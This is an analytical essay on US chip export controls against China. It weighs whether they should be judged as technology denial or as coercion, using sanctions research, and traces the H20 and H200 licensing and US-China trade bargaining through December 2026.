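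The boundary between a strategic embargo and economic warfare is hard to draw for chips. An embargo on missile guidance systems affects little besides missiles, but advanced chips are used in hospitals, banks and phones as well as weapons. The Biden administration described its controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict limits on a few sensitive technologies. Kilcrease replies that the yard "contained all the most important technology", including products likely to be among the most commercially valuable in future. The chip controls take the form of a strategic embargo, but their effects will resemble economic warfare more closely as more of China's economy comes to depend on AI.

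In research on UN sanctions, one purpose of sanctions is to constrain the target. This is close to denial but looser, because sanctions can count as constraining a target even if it ends up with the same weapons. The Security Council may also use the same sanctions to coerce, whereas technology denial does not include an offer to stop if the target behaves better.

The political scientist David Baldwin would group all these purposes under economic sanctions and count achieving any of them as a success. He argues that a sanction is at least partly successful once it leaves the target worse off for not complying. Pape objects that the conditions for success probably differ from one purpose to another, so grouping them together hides what makes each one work. He also argues that no sanction could fail if imposing one already counted as a success.

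Supporters of chip controls should take the second objection seriously, because almost any control raises the target's costs a little and could be called a success on that basis. The denial standard is useful only if someone specifies how much lost capability, delay or extra cost would be enough. Kilcrease recommends that governments decide in advance what would show that a pressure campaign has failed.

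### How the CNAS study sorts its cases

Kilcrease defines economic pressure to include both attempts to change a country's behaviour and attempts to limit its capabilities without expecting its behaviour to change. The study divides its 20 cases into four groups.

| Group | Cases | How the pressure should work |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy embargoes | Cuba, South Africa, Libya (two cases), Iraq | Cut the target off from key markets until its policy costs more than it is worth |
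| Modern sanctions | North Korea, Iran (two cases), Russia, Venezuela (two cases) | Put financial and other pressure on particular people, firms and sectors |
| Technology denial | Cold War trade controls, Chinese telecoms companies, China's AI and chip industries, export controls on Russia | Limit the target's military capabilities |
| Trade coercion | China (two cases), North America, the European allies, the rest of the world | Use tariffs to make governments change their behaviour |

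The study checks every case against 11 criteria that researchers often associate with success, but three of them matter much less for technology denial: reversibility (the sender will lift the pressure if the target complies), a political reason for the target's leaders to give in, and the backing of military force. The most important criterion for denial is a true chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that the sender controls, preferably without much help.

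Kilcrease rates the AI and chip controls a success, the Cold War controls and the telecoms restrictions mixed, and the export controls on Russia a failure. Kilcrease judges each case by whether the United States achieved its stated goal, so the test for the denial cases differs from the test for the embargo on Cuba, which failed because the regime survived. The chip rating is based on narrow, short-term measures, and Kilcrease questions how long the success will last.

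Ratings of this kind need a clear goal. American officials restricted Huawei to protect telephone networks, to punish it for breaking sanctions on Iran and to hold back its technology, and some observers thought the officials wanted to destroy the company. If Huawei survives but falls behind, the restrictions will have held back its technology without destroying it. Kilcrease blames the confusion about goals for much of the difficulty in judging the case.

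The groups also overlap, because embargoes and tariffs are instruments and denial is a purpose. A government can use an export control for any of the purposes in the table. The Cold War case includes President Carter's grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which did nothing to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. The name of a measure is therefore a poor guide to which standard applies, and a better one is what the sender would count as success if the target's policy never changed.

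### Three cases

Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, need specialised parts. A country that refuses to sell Iran those parts is using a strategy of denial, because a shortage means Iran builds fewer centrifuges, or takes longer to build the same number, even if its leaders never consider giving up the enrichment programme.

The oil sanctions on Iran were mainly coercive. Oil and gas brought in roughly 70 to 80 percent of the country's export earnings, and from 2010 the United States tried to cut that income to make Iran halt its nuclear work. In the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits that inspectors could verify and received relief from some of the sanctions. Kilcrease notes that energy revenue also paid for the nuclear programme. Losing that revenue could slow the programme as well as persuade the government to bargain, so both standards can apply. If Iran had become too poor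 to build centrifuges but still refused to negotiate, the sanctions would have succeeded as denial but failed as coercion.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of chips and many less sensitive goods to deny Russia the technology it needed to keep fighting. These controls were part of a campaign that also tried to coerce Russia. Kilcrease treats them and the financial sanctions as separate cases. The controls could have succeeded without changing the Kremlin's mind if Russian factories had produced fewer or worse weapons. Kilcrease rates them a failure because Western electronics kept turning up in Russian weapons and China supplied much of what the West withheld.

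President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was more optimistic seven months into the war. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), he said that the controls had "inflicted tremendous costs" and that Russia was using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

The "cost" of an export control can mean harm that gives a government a reason to change its policy, which is coercion, or an obstacle that leaves the government with less for its money, which is denial. If a missile chip costs Russia three times as much, the control has denied Russia something to the extent that it builds fewer missiles or has to cut back elsewhere. The control has coerced Russia only if the expense helps persuade the Kremlin to change its policy. A dishwasher chip in a weapon is evidence of denial only if the weapon is worse, later or more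 expensive because of it.

A government that threatens to cut off a country's supply of chips unless that country lifts a tariff is using coercion, even if another government restricts the same chips under identical licensing rules for military reasons. In Pape's scheme this is a trade war, because the demand concerns the sender's own wealth. The threat succeeds if the target lifts the tariff the next day without losing any chips, and it fails if the target keeps the tariff and goes without chips for ten years, however much computing power it loses. A government may also drift between denial and coercion, for example by trading away a security control during tariff talks.

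### What the chip controls are for

The main reasons American officials have given for the controls on China are to slow China's military use of the technology, keep the largest possible American lead, limit China's most advanced AI and protect the market share of American companies. None of these aims is a demand that Beijing change a policy, so the coercion standard does not fit them. A control can also serve one of these aims while damaging another.

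The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the official case for slowing military use in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, its October 2022 rule. The bureau writes that China uses advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objects to the use of AI to monitor and track Chinese citizens.

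With the 2022 rule, the bureau wants to keep chips away from people who would misuse them and to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips, which could end up in weapons. Human rights were Pape's example of a reason for sanctions, but the rule does not offer easier access to chips in return for less surveillance.

Although the bureau's stated concerns are mostly military, its controls reach far into civilian industry. Earlier limits on what Americans could do generally applied only if they knew they were contributing to a forbidden use. The bureau argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes this hard to know. The new limits on helping China make advanced chips therefore apply even when nobody can establish what the chips are for. This is a reasonable response to hidden military customers, but it also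 holds back companies that have nothing to do with weapons.

Sullivan had described a more ambitious aim three weeks before the rule. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

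By October 2024, Sullivan was stressing restraint, saying that the fence was high for a narrow set of technologies, but that the yard was small and the administration did not want to expand it needlessly (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) think the 2022 phrase better describes the whole policy. They complain that the administration never clearly defined national security or said what made a technology critical. They also find economic aims in its wider technology policy, including jobs, profits and leverage against unfair competition. They think the main test should be whether the American lead has grown.

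That test does not isolate the effect of denial, because a country can extend its lead by advancing faster as well as by holding its rival back. If China's chips improve by two generations while American chips improve by three, the lead grows, but China might have improved by only two generations even without the controls. The controls might also delay China by several years while the lead shrinks because American companies progress slowly. A growing lead serves the policy Sullivan described, but it meets the denial standard only if China would have been closer without the controls.

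The aim of limiting China's most advanced AI is narrower than that of keeping a general lead in technology, but it applies even when the buyer is not military. The 2022 rule already mentioned limits on China's ability to develop AI. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further and proposed caps on the number of advanced chips that many other countries could buy. Kilcrease explains that the rule treated a country's total computing power as an important influence on how quickly that country could develop AI, and that one explicit goal was to keep a significant share of the world's computing power in the United States. Quantity matters a great deal for this aim, because a few hundred smuggled chips might be enough for some weapons research but would make little difference to a company that needs tens of thousands to train a leading model.

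The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule but kept the idea of denying compute. Its July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a passage quoted by Defense One (2025), the administration calls denying compute to foreign adversaries a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. It also wanted to close gaps in chipmaking controls and explore location checks to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

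The same strategy also calls for spreading American AI systems, computing hardware and standards around the world while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, as quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025). These aims are compatible as long as chips sold to friendly customers stay with them. Commercial interests conflict with denial over sales to China itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimates that China provides nearly a third of the industry's revenue. Companies argue that they need this money for research, and that Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips will help Chinese rivals improve. Kilcrease reports that research spending at the affected companies has stayed strong so far, largely because of the worldwide AI boom.

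In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presents this as a way to strengthen national security. Kilcrease writes that the administration wanted to keep China "addicted" to American technology, and considers the decision a mistake that understates the danger of helping China build advanced AI.

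The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the detailed conditions. Sales must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

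The bureau says these conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply in a way that harms national security. This is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's, since a government can sell a rival a great many chips and still stay ahead. To get the largest possible lead, it should refuse to sell China a chip unless China can get an equally good one elsewhere or the revenue would speed up American progress more than the chip speeds up China's. The limit also applies to each product separately, so it does not cap China's total compute, which includes Chinese chips and smuggled ones.

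The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access is easier to reconcile with the H200 sales if the aim is now to manage how much American compute China gets, although the rule looks like a return to stricter denial. Both this rule and the one governing H200 sales let officials decide which Chinese companies may use the chips, and how many.

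## Whether the sanctions record counts against chip controls

The argument from the sanctions record is short:

1. Sanctions seldom achieve their aims.
2. Chip controls are a kind of sanction.
3. So chip controls will probably fail to achieve theirs.

Supporters of the controls reply that the success rates behind premise 1 measure how often sanctions change policy, which is not the main aim of chip controls. In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, Branstetter (2024) writes that the controls, unlike many past efforts, aim to hold back China's technology rather than change its behaviour. This reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it does not show that the controls will work, and some of the reasons sanctions fail also apply to chip controls.

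### Two meanings of "sanction"

Good evidence supports Premise 1 if the aim is to change a policy. The much-quoted 34 percent success rate comes from Hufbauer and colleagues, who count only changes in the target's policies, behaviour or regime as success. They compare the motives for sanctions to the purposes of criminal law, which they list as punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, and their scores measure something like rehabilitation. Denial is closer to incapacitation, which they do not list, as when prison keeps a burglar from breaking into houses whether or not it reforms him.

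Premise 2 depends on how one defines a sanction. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, argues that scholars should define economic sanctions by the means a government uses, not the goal it pursues, as Clausewitz defined war. A chip control is a sanction by that definition. Hufbauer and colleagues also start from a broad definition, the deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or finance. But they leave most security export controls out of their dataset, and they seldom score how well such controls block the listed goods.

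Premise 2 is therefore true of sanctions in a broad sense, while the evidence for premise 1 covers a narrower group. Similarly, most diets fail, and fasting before surgery is a kind of diet, but the patient is not trying to lose weight, so it would be odd to conclude that the fast will probably fail.

### The cases closest to denial

A sceptic can fix the argument against chip controls by counting only sanctions that aimed to weaken a target's military potential. Hufbauer's 2014 essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, which has updated figures, lists 10 successes and 22 failures in this category. That is a success rate of 31 percent, compared with 34 percent for all 224 cases, so denial seems to do no better than coercion.

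But the category is a poor sample of denial. In the third edition of the dataset it has nine successes. Four come from wars the target lost: Germany in the First World War, Germany and Japan in the Second, and Argentina in the Falklands. Another four are successful coercion, because a government agreed to give up or freeze a weapons programme: South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and, for a time in the 1990s, North Korea. Only Iraq after the first Gulf War looks like denial, because sanctions kept Saddam Hussein short of the resources to rebuild his arsenal, though the United States also used force there.

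The failures are more revealing because they can include long delays. Hufbauer and colleagues write that withholding key components, such as centrifuges and triggering mechanisms, "has no doubt added years" to the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. Yet apart from the North Korean success, they score none of these efforts above 4, and a success needs at least 9. Under the denial standard, the added years would be the main result. They do not estimate how many years each target lost, so their remark does not prove that denial succeeded.

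The Global Sanctions Database, which Felbermayr and colleagues use, has a different problem: it doesn't assign a sanction an outcome until the sanction ends. If a control keeps a rival three years behind for fifteen years, the database lists it as "still in place" for all fifteen. If the sender then drops the control because the rival has caught up, officials are unlikely to call it a success when they announce the decision. A denial measure that lasts as long as the sender hopes can therefore never count as a success in this database. The database's nine objectives also don't include denial, so a coder would have to file a chip control under something like "prevent a war" or "other".

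Hufbauer and colleagues avoid this problem because they also score sanctions that are still running, but their figures on duration can mislead in a similar way. They find that successful sanctions last 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5. A long coercive campaign usually means that the target has refused to give in, but controls meant to deny technology have not failed if they are still keeping it from the target after eight years. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, as expecting the chip controls to achieve much of their purpose in "five or six years", which is longer than the average successful sanction lasts.

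### Why the reply proves less than it seems to

Sanctions do not usually work even when they make no demand for policy change. In the United Nations cases, sanctions that aimed to constrain a target were effective only 27 percent of the time, even by a fairly low standard. A demand for policy change therefore cannot be the only thing that makes sanctions fail.

The 27 percent figure is not a forecast for chip controls. Many UN targets are armed groups that can buy weapons from a large number of sellers, while only a few firms can supply advanced chips or the tools to make them. But China, unlike a rebel faction, can set up its own chip industry. The first difference makes chip controls more likely to work and the second makes them less likely to, and nobody has a large enough sample of technology embargoes to show which matters more. Kilcrease's study for CNAS has only four technology-denial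 cases and rates one of them a success.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk are right that a sanction that fails to coerce may still succeed as policy, for instance by constraining the target or buying time for negotiations. But that possibility does not show that chip controls succeed, even if a critic has judged them by the wrong test.

Other critics already use the right test. Steinfeld (2025) takes the aims of American export controls as given and argues that in many ways the controls fail to meet them or risk failing, partly because they burden American firms in chip research and design, where those firms are strongest. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argues that no firm keeps a chokepoint for long, because engineers can usually find more than one way to make a product. Neither argument relies on the sanctions record, so the reply about policy change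 does not answer them.

### Findings that carry over

A sanction coerces only if it cuts the target off from goods or money, the loss hurts people with some power, and those people decide that the disputed policy is not worth the loss. Denial also requires the cutoff, but after that it requires only that the target fail to replace what it has lost. Findings about trade and substitution therefore apply to both coercion and denial, while findings about the decision to give in apply only to coercion.

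The distinction between coercion and denial helps supporters of chip controls to some extent. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions usually do large and often lasting economic damage to the target, and that this damage often fails to change its policy. Sanctions therefore tend to fail at a step that denial does not need. But economic damage does not prove lost capability, since a country can lose billions in trade and still protect the few factories that matter to its army.

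A target that sees sanctions coming can prepare for them, so Biersteker and van Bergeijk suggest that governments can preserve surprise by planning for contingencies, deliberating briefly and acting quickly. Warning does at least as much damage when the aim is to deny a technology, because a machine delivered the week before a ban can run for years afterwards. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese imports of American chipmaking technology surged before the 2022 controls took effect.

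Adaptation could even leave the target stronger than it would have been without the controls. Stimson Center argues that China's earlier efforts to build a chip industry disappointed partly because Chinese technology companies preferred better and cheaper foreign products. The controls took that choice away and gave struggling Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China had subsidised its toolmakers for more than a decade. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. The earlier subsidies weaken the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not the claim that they made Chinese customers more willing to buy from Chinese suppliers. A sanctions dataset cannot show whether adaptation outweighs the loss, because that depends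 on China's output.

**Sanctioned countries can shift their trade to other partners.** Felbermayr and colleagues cite research in which Russia's trade costs with China, India and Turkey fell after the 2022 sanctions, perhaps by enough to leave Russia better off overall. Such a shift is harder with advanced AI chips because no large neutral country has a spare supply. Diversion has to take other forms, such as smuggling or renting foreign data centres.

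According to the same review, American pressure on third countries did significantly more harm to Cuba's welfare than the direct loss of trade with the United States. This gives some support to rules like the foreign direct product rule, which also reach sellers in other countries, although Cuba is a small economy that can do little to reward countries for defying Washington.

Hufbauer writes that a coalition becomes harder to hold together as it grows and as the sanctions drag on. In the early 1980s, European governments refused to help the United States stop a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union, and some wondered whether the sanctions were aimed at their own firms. Long-term denial gives allies more time to tire of the cost, and it makes some defections more serious. If one ally keeps trading with a country under general sanctions, the pressure falls roughly in proportion to that trade,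 but a single sale of the right machine can provide the capability that the other allies are withholding. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules, and how American analysts later found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Leaked chips usually do less damage than leaked tools, because a chip adds only its own computing power while a tool can make many chips.

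### Findings that do not

Sanctions succeed more often against democracies and friends than against autocracies and enemies. This pattern seems to count against a policy aimed at China, but it disappears in the military cases.

| Target | Success rate, all goals | Success rate, weakening military potential |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 28% | 37% (7 of 19) |
| Mixed regime | 34% | 50% (2 of 4) |
| Democracy | 47% | 0% (0 of 6) |
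| Cordial relations with the sender | 46% | 50% (2 of 4) |
| Neutral relations | 33% | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Antagonistic relations | 19% | 40% (6 of 15) |

In the category nearest to denial, the table does not support the usual rule about regime type. This makes sense, because the rule depends on voters and opposition parties pressing a government to give in, and a Chinese factory without a lithography machine is equally constrained under any form of government. The table does not show that sanctions work better against autocracies, though, because the groups are tiny and several of the successes against enemies came in wars.

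Regime type may still matter because a government that can direct scarce goods to favoured users can give its weapons laboratories first pick of whatever chips it has, and let consumers and start-ups go without. That makes it harder to deny a small number of chips to the army than a large number to the whole AI industry.

The size of the demand is also irrelevant to denial, since the sender is not demanding anything. The nearest equivalent is how hard the capability is to replace, and the record of sanctions with small political demands provides no evidence about that.

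Leaders also resist sanctions because giving in would make them look weak and invite further demands. Denial does not require the target to give in, so a leader's pride cannot defeat it directly, though pride can affect how hard the target works to develop substitutes. Kumar (2022) warned that export controls might strengthen Beijing's resolve to make advanced chips at home despite the cost.

The finding that threats succeed more often than imposed sanctions may reverse when the goal is denial. A threat to withhold chips denies the target nothing until the sender carries it out, and in the meantime it gives the target a reason to stockpile them. Supporters of denial therefore cannot claim the kind of success that improves the sanctions record when researchers count targets that gave in to a threat alone.

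### Could the denial standard ever count a control as a failure?

Supporters of chip controls can say the controls are working if Chinese chips fall behind, and if the chips improve, they can say the improvement would have been faster without the controls. Shortly before the October 2022 rules, Kumar wrote that export controls might only slow China's progress towards its own advanced chips. Kumar meant this as a criticism, but a supporter could agree and count the delay as success.

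Part of the answer is that the coercion standard also requires a counterfactual. When a government changes course under sanctions, analysts have to judge whether it would have done so anyway, and scholars still disagree about Suriname. A standard that relies on an unobservable comparison is hard to apply but not meaningless.

Denial can also fail in recognisable ways. The target might get the same goods elsewhere at the same time and price. It might lose the goods but reach the same capability another way. Or the controls might speed up the target's own industry so much that it ends up more capable than it would have been without them, as the Stimson Center fears.

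The objection applies more strongly to how officials have described their goals. Jake Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" fits any lead, because even a disappointing one may have been the largest possible. Raimondo gave a date but no quantity. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, a defender of the controls says no system is leakproof and the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". That goal is sensible, but it is compatible with a great deal of smuggling. A claim that smuggled chips will supply less than a tenth of China's AI computing power in 2028 would be much easier to refute.

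Baldwin thinks scholars should judge a policy by the goals its makers really had, because politicians like to announce modest goals so that they can claim success later. It would be dishonest for a government to impose sanctions to change another country's policy, fail, and then say that its aim had been denial all along. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the chip controls, because Sullivan described the aim of a larger lead before the October 2022 rules. A milder version would apply if officials kept lowering the amount of delay that counts as enough.

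### Is the final aim still to influence China?

Another objection is that denial is ultimately meant to affect China's behaviour too. The United States wants China to have fewer chips so that it can deter a war over Taiwan or, failing that, win one, and deterrence succeeds only if Beijing decides not to fight. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2025), the view that export controls can both weaken adversaries and influence their behaviour through signalling dates to a 1979 article by the congressman Jonathan Bingham.

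The objection is right about many of the motives, but those motives do not turn denial into coercion. Baldwin points out that most goals are means to some higher end. People lock a medicine cabinet so that a child will grow up healthy, and it still makes sense to ask whether the lock holds. Controls that weakened Chinese forces would still have achieved denial if deterrence failed, and the weakness would then matter even more. Baldwin similarly notes that people take it for granted that the Allies stopped trading with Germany and Japan in the Second World War, so they seldom ask how the fighting would have gone if both countries could have bought American oil.

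Still, anyone who defends chip controls as a way to prevent war also has to argue that the lost capability is large enough to affect Beijing's judgement, and that the effect would make war less likely. A control can succeed as denial and still make the behaviour it was supposed to prevent more likely. Hufbauer and colleagues give the American sanctions on Japan in 1940–41 the lowest possible score and judge that they made a negative contribution. Those sanctions did deny Japan oil, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor within months of losing it.

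### Baldwin's comparison with the alternatives

Both standards test whether a measure achieved something. Baldwin argues that a government must also consider the measure's cost and the alternatives. To show that sanctions are a poor tool, a critic must show that another tool is better. In his example, telling someone that swimming is a poor way to travel is not much use if the only alternative is to sink.

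Baldwin breaks success into five parts: how far the measure achieves its goals, what it costs the sender, what it costs the target, how much the sender has at stake, and how much the target has at stake, which indicates how difficult the task is. He explains why the target's costs matter with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which you buy a bullet and your enemy buys a bulletproof vest. You wasted your money if the vest was cheap, but spent it very well if the vest was expensive.

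China's spending on its own chip industry is a cost of the controls only where it exceeds what China would have spent anyway, since China was already paying for part of that industry before the controls. The extra spending may also bring returns beyond protection from the controls, because a chip industry can earn money and supply an army for decades. If the industry eventually succeeds, the country that imposed the controls will have pushed its rival into a good investment.

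Under the coercion standard, Baldwin's argument means that a low success rate does not settle whether to use sanctions. Estimates of how often countries succeed when they start a war range from 40 to 72 percent, but Baldwin distrusts them because scholars of war seldom define victory carefully or subtract the losses. A sanction with a one-in-ten chance of success may be the best choice if the alternatives are a war and a diplomatic note. Felbermayr and colleagues similarly suggest that even a 30 percent chance of success may be worthwhile, because sanctions usually cost the sender little.

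For the denial standard, the lesson is that a control can deny a great deal and still be a mistake. It has to work better than the realistic alternatives, which for chips include selling everything, selling older models under conditions, restricting only the tools, and spending more on research at home. Doing nothing also has consequences. Critics said that President Carter should have done nothing about grain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but doing nothing would have meant going ahead with the largest Russian grain deal on record. Similarly, without chip controls, China would go on buying each new generation of chips.

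Baldwin also borrows the economist Herbert Simon's rule for comparing a cheap option with an expensive one, which is to add whatever the savings could buy to the cheap option. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that the controls would cost American toolmakers between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion a year in sales. Suppose a broad control costs $5 billion a year and delays China by three years, while a narrow one costs $1 billion and delays it by two. The fair comparison is between three years of delay and two years plus whatever American firms could achieve with the income from another $4 billion in annual sales. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the narrow control is better when that income would put American firms more than a year further ahead. A government that considered only denial would still choose the broad control, because it delays China longer.

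## Using one control both to deny and to bargain

A government that withholds a technology for military reasons may later be tempted to offer it in return for something else it wants. But coercion requires the target to believe that the restriction will end if it complies, while denial works best when everyone expects the restriction to stay. A government can't bargain with a restriction that it can't lift, and lifting one as a reward gives the target the technology that the restriction was meant to keep from it.

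Denial depends on expectations less directly than coercion does. A chip that stays out of China this year adds nothing to China's computing power this year, whatever people expect of next year. But expectations still affect denial by changing what people do in the meantime. If a control is open to negotiation, the target has a reason to find something to trade for it, such as a restriction of its own, and the sender's companies have a reason to lobby. Allied suppliers who give up Chinese customers must wonder whether American competitors will be selling to those customers after the next summit.

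Describing a control as a means of denial also weakens it as a tool of coercion. When Jake Sullivan said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible", he gave Beijing no reason to think that any concession would restore its access to the chips.

The effect on the target's search for substitutes is less obvious. Suppose a Chinese cloud company could spend 10 billion yuan helping a local supplier develop an AI chip. The project would bring in 15 billion if American chips stayed unavailable, but only 4 billion if they came back, because most customers would prefer them. The company would therefore gain 5 billion under a permanent ban and lose 6 billion under free trade. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it expects to bring in 9.5 billion, less than it would spend, so it probably won't invest.

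A control that might be lifted can therefore discourage private firms from developing substitutes, which is a reason to keep them uncertain. But the Chinese government can remove the uncertainty by limiting imports of American chips. The supplier then has a protected market whatever Washington decides, and the project is worth close to 5 billion again. Beijing also has a security reason to limit imports, since a foreign government that has cut off supplies once may do it again in a crisis. The sender then does badly by both standards, because the target buys chips while it can and keeps building replacements.

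Sellers have trouble planning too. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that when chips are delivered depends partly on production capacity that companies must book long in advance. A company that books capacity for China may find the market closed by the time the chips are ready.

### "Light switch" diplomacy in the Cold War

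American presidents faced the same problem in the Cold War. They had agreed on an embargo with CoCom's other members, but American law, including the Export Administration Act of 1979, also let them restrict exports for foreign policy reasons. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Presidents Carter and Reagan used this power to respond to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland.

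Officials on Carter's National Security Council called for "conditioned flexibility". They wanted to influence Soviet behaviour by controlling goods that CoCom allowed its members to sell, such as equipment for oil and gas exploration and common computer products. At other times, State Department officials wanted to ease technology controls to win Soviet agreement on arms control.

Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts and keep customers. CoCom's other members had joined an embargo on military technology and refused to let it become "a political instrument". They also objected that Washington was presenting foreign policy aims as national security.

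The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American licences. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the ban that November, while Poland was still under martial law, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

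The ban had two purposes, and this was part of the trouble. Officially it was a response to events in Poland, so it should have ended when martial law did. But some American officials opposed the pipeline itself because gas sales would earn Moscow foreign currency, and no reform in Poland would have removed that objection. The ban neither ended martial law nor stopped the pipeline.

### From the H20 to the H200

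Under President Biden, officials treated the chip controls on China as non-negotiable. The second Trump administration brought them into trade talks within months.

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. That spring it also restricted sales to China of American chip-design software. It reversed the H20 block in July, according to *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee (Feith 2026). By August, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it was allowing sales of both the chip and the software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

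Beijing had a lot to bargain with. A notice it issued in 2024 barred, in principle, exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. According to Feith, Beijing also threatened to retaliate over the September 2025 rule on firms at least half owned by a listed company, and the administration shelved the rule. That November, Washington agreed to suspend the ownership rule and Beijing its mineral ban, each for a year.

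The H200 decision followed in December. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which had been the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule requires them to go through an American laboratory for testing, which lets the U.S. government collect a 25 percent tariff.

China was slow to buy H200s. Tang and Tran describe reports that officials warned companies against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary, and sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. No H200s had arrived by April, according to Feith. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong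 Kong. Beijing allowed some deliveries in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Two reports in November showed how much approvals had exceeded deliveries. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives a congressional committee's figures for Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its rival AMD. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) covers what happened to the H200s.

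| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell | More than 3.4 million | PBS News |
| Washington approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | PBS News |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained | About 10,000 each | AsiaOne |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had included all the chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, far less than the price of an H200. Either most of the chips were still unsold or the estimate is too high.

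### The position in December 2026

By late 2026 the trade truce was also affecting enforcement. Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, held up action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump had approved such action in May, in August and on 5 November. Lutnick reportedly warned that it "will start a trade war with China". His department denied part of the account. But according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

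Licensing figures do not show this drawback of bargaining. The suspected diversion would have been illegal under rules already in force, and Washington had not promised China that it would tolerate smuggling. But once a truce depends partly on export controls, enforcing the existing ones can look like an escalation.

The administration issued its rule on remote access on 16 November. The next day Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and left the chip dispute unresolved. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new rule (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of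 control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

As of early December, the January rule still allows licences for the H200, but Nvidia is not shipping under them and Beijing limits what may enter China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sales of older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate about the exports on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The suspension of the ownership rule expires the same day.

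### What Washington obtained and what it released

By the coercion standard, the 2025 restrictions may have been a modest success. China loosened its controls on minerals within months, if that was what Washington wanted. The demand was narrow and precise, the kind that targets of sanctions accept most often. But Washington mainly regained access to materials it could buy before, and Beijing has only suspended its ban.

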